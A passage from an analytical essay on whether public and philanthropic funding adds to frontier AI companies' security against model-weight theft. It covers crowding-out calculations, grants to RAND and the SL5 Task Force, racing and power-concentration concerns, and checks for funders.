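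Public help could also lead companies to spend less on their own security. Suppose a developer would lose $50 billion from a theft, and government counter-intelligence halved the chance of theft from 10% to 5% before the developer spent anything extra. The developer would then cut its own extra spending from $800 million to about $510 million, leaving a 1.4% chance of theft. That is lower than the 2% it would have accepted without help, but higher than the 1% it would have reached by still spending $800 million. The spending cut would therefore lose about 40% of the risk reduction that the government's help could have provided.

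Government help can also lead a company to spend more, if it makes the company's own spending more effective. Against a leading intelligence agency, the developer with an $8 billion loss spent nothing extra, because each dollar bought so little protection. If classified warnings helped it choose where to spend and made each dollar ten times as effective, it would spend $200 million and halve the chance of theft. So governments should be more willing to provide information and tests that lead companies to do further work than services that replace work they already do. Governments could also make the help conditional, for example by having an agency share its best warnings only with developers that had fixed the weaknesses it found in its last test.

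## What would outside money add?

Outside money adds most when it pays for something useful that no AI company would have bought, such as research that all of them can use. A grant towards a company's ordinary security would mostly save its shareholders money. Donors seem to have avoided such grants. The funding described below went to researchers, standard-writers and start-ups, and none of it to a frontier developer. But the sums are small compared with the companies' own budgets, and it is often hard to tell what they changed.

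### What outsiders have paid for

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave RAND at least $32 million in six gifts, and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decided how to use them. According to Open Philanthropy, he put the first $5.5 million into a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* also lists a graduate school and a centre for China studies among the uses of a $10.5 million gift in October 2023.

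The most relevant gift is probably the $6 million that Matheny allocated in August 2024 to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, as Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* notes. Open Philanthropy lists another $5 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* describe gifts of $2.5 million each, whose purposes again include training and general research. So $32 million is a very generous upper limit on what these gifts contributed to AI companies' security.

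Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants for many causes. These include $1.022 million for the same RAND centre, $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, and $53,000 for Seldon Labs, which supports security start-ups. Together these three are about 4% of the round. The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year in total, according to its *Secure AI Grant*.

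The industry's own funding for AI security research may not be going toward protecting companies' weights or secrets. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that the Frontier Model Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations. This is probably the AI Safety Fund, to which Tallinn also contributed. The Forum has named 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that received more than $5 million of it. Three are on cybersecurity, and they measure how well AI models can attack computer systems or help people who do. None of the 11 is about protecting a company's weights or secrets. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the remaining money is reserved for narrow projects on urgent problems, which could still include that kind of protection.

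Venture investors have put in more. Irregular, the security start-up, announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, more than twice Tallinn's whole 2025 round. Irregular also has close ties to the donor-funded work. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on model weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

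The case for giving more rests partly on a headcount. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have done significant work on five neglected problems in AI security, the equivalent of 40 to 60 working full-time. Perhaps 30 to 40 of them worked on protecting weights and algorithms from theft, compared with 150 to 200 people on securing critical infrastructure. She calls her investigation relatively shallow and says she probably missed work that isn't public. That matters a lot, because Anthropic alone probably has at least 150 security staff. Her figures are decent evidence that few people work in public on stopping the most capable attackers, but little evidence of how much the companies do in private.

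### When a gift replaces the company's own spending

Crowding out means that a company cuts its own spending because somebody else has paid. The hypothetical developer from the private calculation, which faced a $50 billion loss and a 10% chance of theft, chose to spend $0.8 billion on extra security and accept a 2% chance. Suppose that a donor gives it g billion dollars of security and the company adds x billion of its own. The company now minimises

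5/(1 + 5(g + x)) + x

The company still wants total security spending of $0.8 billion, so if the donor gives $0.5 billion, the company cuts its own spending from $0.8 billion to $0.3 billion. The total and the chance of theft don't change, and the company is $0.5 billion richer.

If the donor gives $1.5 billion, the company spends nothing extra. Total spending rises by only $0.7 billion, from $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion, and the chance of theft falls to about 1.2%. Additionality, the spending that would not have happened without the gift, is then about 47 cents per dollar given.

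| What the outsider offers | Outsider pays | Company pays | Total | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion | 2% |
| A gift of $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.8 billion | 2% |
| A gift of $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0 | $1.5 billion | 1.2% |
| Half of every dollar spent | $0.61 billion | $0.61 billion | $1.21 billion | 1.4% |
| $0.7 billion, if the company still spends $0.8 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.5 billion | 1.2% |

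The $1.5 billion gift would save outsiders about $3.3 billion a year in expected losses if a theft would cost them $400 billion, as in the earlier calculation of the social gap. But the deal in the last row of the table buys the same protection for less than half the price, and the company would gladly accept it. The condition is hard to check, though, because security budgets are secret. A company that had planned to spend $0.8 billion could say that it had planned $0.4 billion and ask the donor for the rest.

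Real gifts are also far too small for the third row. Coefficient Giving expected to give a little over $1 billion in 2026 across all its work on AI safety and related fields. In this model, a gift of less than $0.8 billion would not change the chance of theft if the company could use it in place of its own purchases. Real companies adjust their budgets less exactly than the model assumes, so a security team might keep its budget and treat a $5 million gift as extra money. But that depends on the company's managers not noticing the gift.

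### What companies are unlikely to pay for

Research can avoid the problem because it can increase the protection each dollar buys. If a research project doubled that protection for the hypothetical company, the company would cut its own spending from $0.8 billion to about $0.61 billion, but the chance of theft would still fall from 2% to 1.4%. To get the same result with a subsidy, an outsider would have to pay half of the company's security bill, or about $0.61 billion, and pay again for each additional company. Few research projects will double the protection per dollar, but a $10 million project could achieve far less than that and still be a better use of money than a subsidy.

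A single company has little reason to fund work that its rivals can use for free. If a $30 million project would save each of six companies $10 million, none will pay for it alone, even though together they would save $60 million. RAND's five-level scale is the best real example of such work. The evidence that companies would not have produced it themselves is only fair. Anthropic had already published its own safety levels in 2023, so companies can write such scales, but none had produced one that its competitors also used.

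The case for outside funding of common standards is harder to make, because several bodies now write them. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 security measures against 31 feasible routes of attack. RAND thinks a company could put these measures in place within six to 12 months. A company near SL3 could have worked out most of the list itself, but it would have had no reason to publish it for smaller developers.

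Two months earlier, the European standards body ETSI had published requirements for AI computing platforms. They ban remote logins to the most powerful accounts and call for separation between customers who share a chip, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). The US standards agency, NIST, also has a voluntary draft on AI data centres. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft is likely to influence government contracts and puts more of the burden on data centre operators than on the model's owner. A donor who paid for another standard at this level would probably add very little, whereas far fewer standards cover the top of RAND's scale.

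A company can pay for an independent test and then keep a bad result to itself. Outside money can pay for a tester who doesn't need the company's next contract. The nearest large example concerns the testing of models rather than defences. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*, a copy of a grant record, lists $10.9 million over two years for secure enclaves, sealed-off parts of a computer, for evaluating frontier models. These could let outsiders examine a model without receiving its weights, so that testing doesn't create another copy to steal. Companies do hire outside testers, and the best reason to think they would not have built the enclaves themselves is that enclaves mainly help people who want to check on them. This is an inference from the companies' motives, which nobody seems to have tested.

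Hardware and buildings take so long to develop that someone has to start before any company is sure it needs them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a building that would run finished models at SL5, with links that physically carry data in only one direction and mathematical proofs that critical components work as intended. RAND says it could be built today with existing technology. Because its software would be fixed and its outside connections very limited, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would be of little use for training new models or serving millions of customers. Companies probably would not have designed it, because it would have earned them almost nothing.

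Advocacy could be the cheapest option if it works. In the earlier calculation, a developer that counted a tenth of the harm to outsiders raised its own security spending from $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. A $3 million campaign with a 5% chance of causing this increase would lead the company to spend an additional $15 million on average, five times the campaign's cost.

Some people inside the companies may welcome the pressure. The chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Washington think tank, writes in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the security chief of one AI company encouraged IST's staff to keep pushing for higher security standards. A security chief who has to argue with colleagues over every delay has good reason to want outside pressure. But this is one anecdote from an organisation raising money, and it doesn't show that any company spent more as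 a result. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) suggested stronger incentives, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a given level of security.

### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force is the clearest test of what donors can add. It is an attempt to describe SL5, the top level of RAND's scale. IST set it up in March 2025 with support from Coefficient Giving, and neither has disclosed the amount. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also donated to IST in 2025, so a little of the companies' own money may have reached the task force too.

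The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in March 2026 as a preliminary draft. Its 43 controls, in 10 groups, modify a catalogue of security measures that the US government already uses. Having fewer controls doesn't make SL5 easier than SL3, for which RAND lists six times as many, because the SL5 draft covers only work that a company must begin years ahead. It also assumes that the company will meet most of the rules for secret US defence systems.

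A company that followed it would have to work very differently:

- Research and training would run on a network with no connection to the outside world. The model weights would sit inside it in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave.
- Anything too large for that limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. This could rule out training one model across several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem.
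- Programmers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Every program would need testing and a cryptographic signature first.
- Protected rooms would have no windows unless safety codes required them, no wireless devices and double-doored entrances. At least two people with the highest of five internal clearances would have to be present.

The Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. It doesn't ask anyone to adopt SL5 now, but having the option can be very valuable even if nobody is likely to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $20 million of early design work would let the hypothetical company reach the social optimum one year sooner if it ever decided to. Stopping at its private optimum costs society $4 billion a year. If there is a 10% chance that the company will want the option, the design work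 has an expected value of $400 million.

No company appears to have adopted the standard, and none could fully comply with it yet because most of it is still to come. Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, among others, but note that being listed isn't an endorsement. More than 100 people took part, up from around 40 when Thiergart gave her talk in May 2025. Busy security engineers don't usually give their time to a document they consider useless, so this participation is modest evidence of interest.

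A better sign is that the Task Force has since become a separate organisation and is building prototype data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a notice from the research training programme MATS. If a developer contributed a few of its own racks or engineers to that project, it would give a donor stronger evidence than acknowledgements do.

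It is unclear whether the companies would have done this without a donor. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that on the default path, SL5 will probably not exist by the time AI can automate AI research. The think tank had a project to promote, but its view fits what the companies say. Anthropic, for example, has declined to promise even SL4 on its own. Chip design is another reason to doubt that the companies would reach SL5 without outside help. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to protect a model in memory, and that commercial designs don't try to resist physical attacks on the chip. A chip maker needs years of notice to change that, and a request from one customer may not be enough. However, Anthropic started its own "moonshot" security projects in April 2026, a month after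 the draft appeared. The company may have been planning them anyway, in which case the donor contributed less than it appears.

Donors cannot close some of the gaps. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting can be good enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data. In her talk, Thiergart also said that government clearances are too slow for the industry, and that frontier engineers won't move to the desert to live beside a data centre.

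### Where a specialist adds most

Donors also pay to train people, and the question of additionality applies to careers too. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* reports shortages across the field, worst in infrastructure security, hardware and verification (checking what other people's AI systems are doing). It recommends that people with security experience apply for jobs now, because they can learn what they need about AI faster than an AI researcher can learn security. Chaver most wants mid-career engineers from AI companies, large cloud providers and national security, along with people who can write standards. She also mentions that her employer, Coefficient Giving, funds career changes.

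Beginners have a harder time. 80,000 Hours suggests that they become expert in one narrow subject or join a research fellowship, but many fellowships also call for experience. The SL5 team's training places require at least three years of engineering work. Many of the employers are also small, so a new recruit may have nobody senior to learn from.

Frontier developers pay very well, so they can usually fill a security job. If the next-best applicant would have done the job 90% as well, a new hire adds the remaining 10%. Outside the companies, one more full-time person would add about 2% to Chaver's figure of 40 to 60. One more at Anthropic would increase its security team by between 0.2% and 0.7%. That favours outside work for people who can manage without much supervision. The argument is weaker for somebody with a rare skill, such as securing AI chips, because a company might otherwise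 leave the post empty. A few years inside a company may also be the only way to learn which security measures its engineers would tolerate.

The case for training programmes is therefore mixed. Companies have a reason to train too few people, since rivals can hire them away. But high salaries give engineers their own reason to retrain, and if a donor pays for a course whose graduates all go to Anthropic, the money mostly saves Anthropic some recruitment costs.

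### Rich companies, racing and power

The simplest objection is that the companies have far more money than the donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026 across all its causes, which is at most 0.03% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June. As with public money, that rules out paying for equipment and ordinary staff. The objection is much weaker for shared research or independent tests, because a lack of cash was never the obstacle to those. But it should still affect how grants are designed. For example, a donor might reasonably pay for the first prototype of a secure data centre and expect companies to pay for the second.

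Another objection is that better security could make things worse by encouraging a race. *Hot Take*, an online post about securing AI labs, compares two extremes. If anybody could steal any model, nobody would make money from training one, so few would invest. If theft were impossible, whoever won the race could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be enormous. Each step towards better security therefore makes racing a little more attractive.

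The post also raises the best reply, which is that investors don't seem to care very much about theft. They put $40 billion into OpenAI in one funding round, at a time when several governments could probably have stolen its models. This may be because better security adds little to the expected value of a lead. As a rough example, suppose a lead is worth $10 billion and a theft would destroy half of it. Cutting the chance of theft from 10% to 2% raises the lead's expected value from $9.5 billion to $9.9 billion, a gain of about 4%, which is unlikely to decide whether anyone builds a data centre.

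Governments might react more strongly than investors. A state that can no longer steal American models may spend more on its own or try to sabotage the American ones. Chaver mentions the risk of a pre-emptive strike. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to rise steeply once AI does much of the research, and sees that as a reason for strong security even if China has caught up. Her argument supports a defence that stops sabotage as well as theft, but it doesn't show that a rival state would refrain from attacking while that defence was being built.

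Weak security can also fuel a race, because a leading developer that expects its technology to be stolen has less time for testing. 80,000 Hours adds that countries would find it hard to agree to limit AI development unless they could secure the systems involved and check what the others were running. The racing objection seems too weak to rule out funding, but it is a good reason to prefer projects that also help with verification.

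The worry about concentrated power is more serious. If nobody can copy a company's model and few people are allowed near it, the company's managers or its government could misuse it with less chance of anyone finding out. Theft is a poor remedy, since it gives the model to whoever has the best spies and does not benefit the public. Some SL5 measures would also restrain insiders, such as requiring two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, so that a rogue executive would need an accomplice.

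But the company would choose both of them. Under the draft standard, a company's own security chief can also certify that its buildings comply. A donor could require an outside inspector as a condition of further support, and could pay for tools that let outsiders test a model without being able to take a copy. If a company wanted the security improvements but refused the inspector, the donor would have a reason to withhold the money.

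### Donors and investors

Heavy security spending by AI companies weakens the case for a donor to make a grant, but it helps investors in security firms because it means more customers. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic spends $50 million to $300 million a year on tools, outside testers and contractors. If five developers each spent that much, the market would be worth $250 million to $1.5 billion a year, and a firm that won a fifth of it would sell $50 million to $300 million a year. Those sales could justify an $80 million investment even if every customer would otherwise have built the same tools itself and the investment had made no model safer.

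A donor may do the most good by funding a product that nobody will buy yet, such as one that only SL5 requires. According to 80,000 Hours, security is a crowded market, but very few firms in it work on defending against states. It expects demand to grow as AI companies expand and new rules take effect. If it's right, investors will fund some of the work that donors now pay for, and a donor should plan to stop funding that work.

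For funders who want both a profit and a safer world, it matters whether ordinary investors would have put up the money anyway. Irregular didn't need charity to raise $80 million, so a donor who bought part of that round would mostly have displaced another investor. The Foresight Institute sensibly asks for-profit applicants to explain why they need a grant, and it would help to ask non-profits too.

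There is also a conflict of interest. People from Irregular helped write RAND's scale and contributed to the SL5 standard, and the firm may later sell products that help companies meet them. Their expertise is probably worth the risk, since few others know the subject as well. But a funder should make sure that a standard describes what a defence must achieve, without favouring one supplier's method.

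### Checks for a proposal

A funder could put most proposals through these checks in a few weeks:

- **Ask the likely buyers.** Find out from the security teams of at least two frontier developers whether they plan to pay for the same thing within two years. If they do, the grant can only bring it forward, and the funder should value it by the months gained.
- **Name the attacker.** Work that matters mainly against states is more likely to be additional than protection against criminals.
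- **Look for overlap.** Compare a proposed standard with those from RAND, NIST, ETSI and the SL5 team, and ask which requirement is new.
- **Ask the company to contribute.** Engineers' time, access to a test cluster or a share of the cost would all show that it might use the result. A company that offers nothing probably won't.
- **Set a date for adoption.** For example, the funder could stop paying if no developer has tried a prototype within 18 months.
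- **Decide who may inspect it.** If the project would make a model much harder to steal, somebody outside the company should be able to check how the company uses it.
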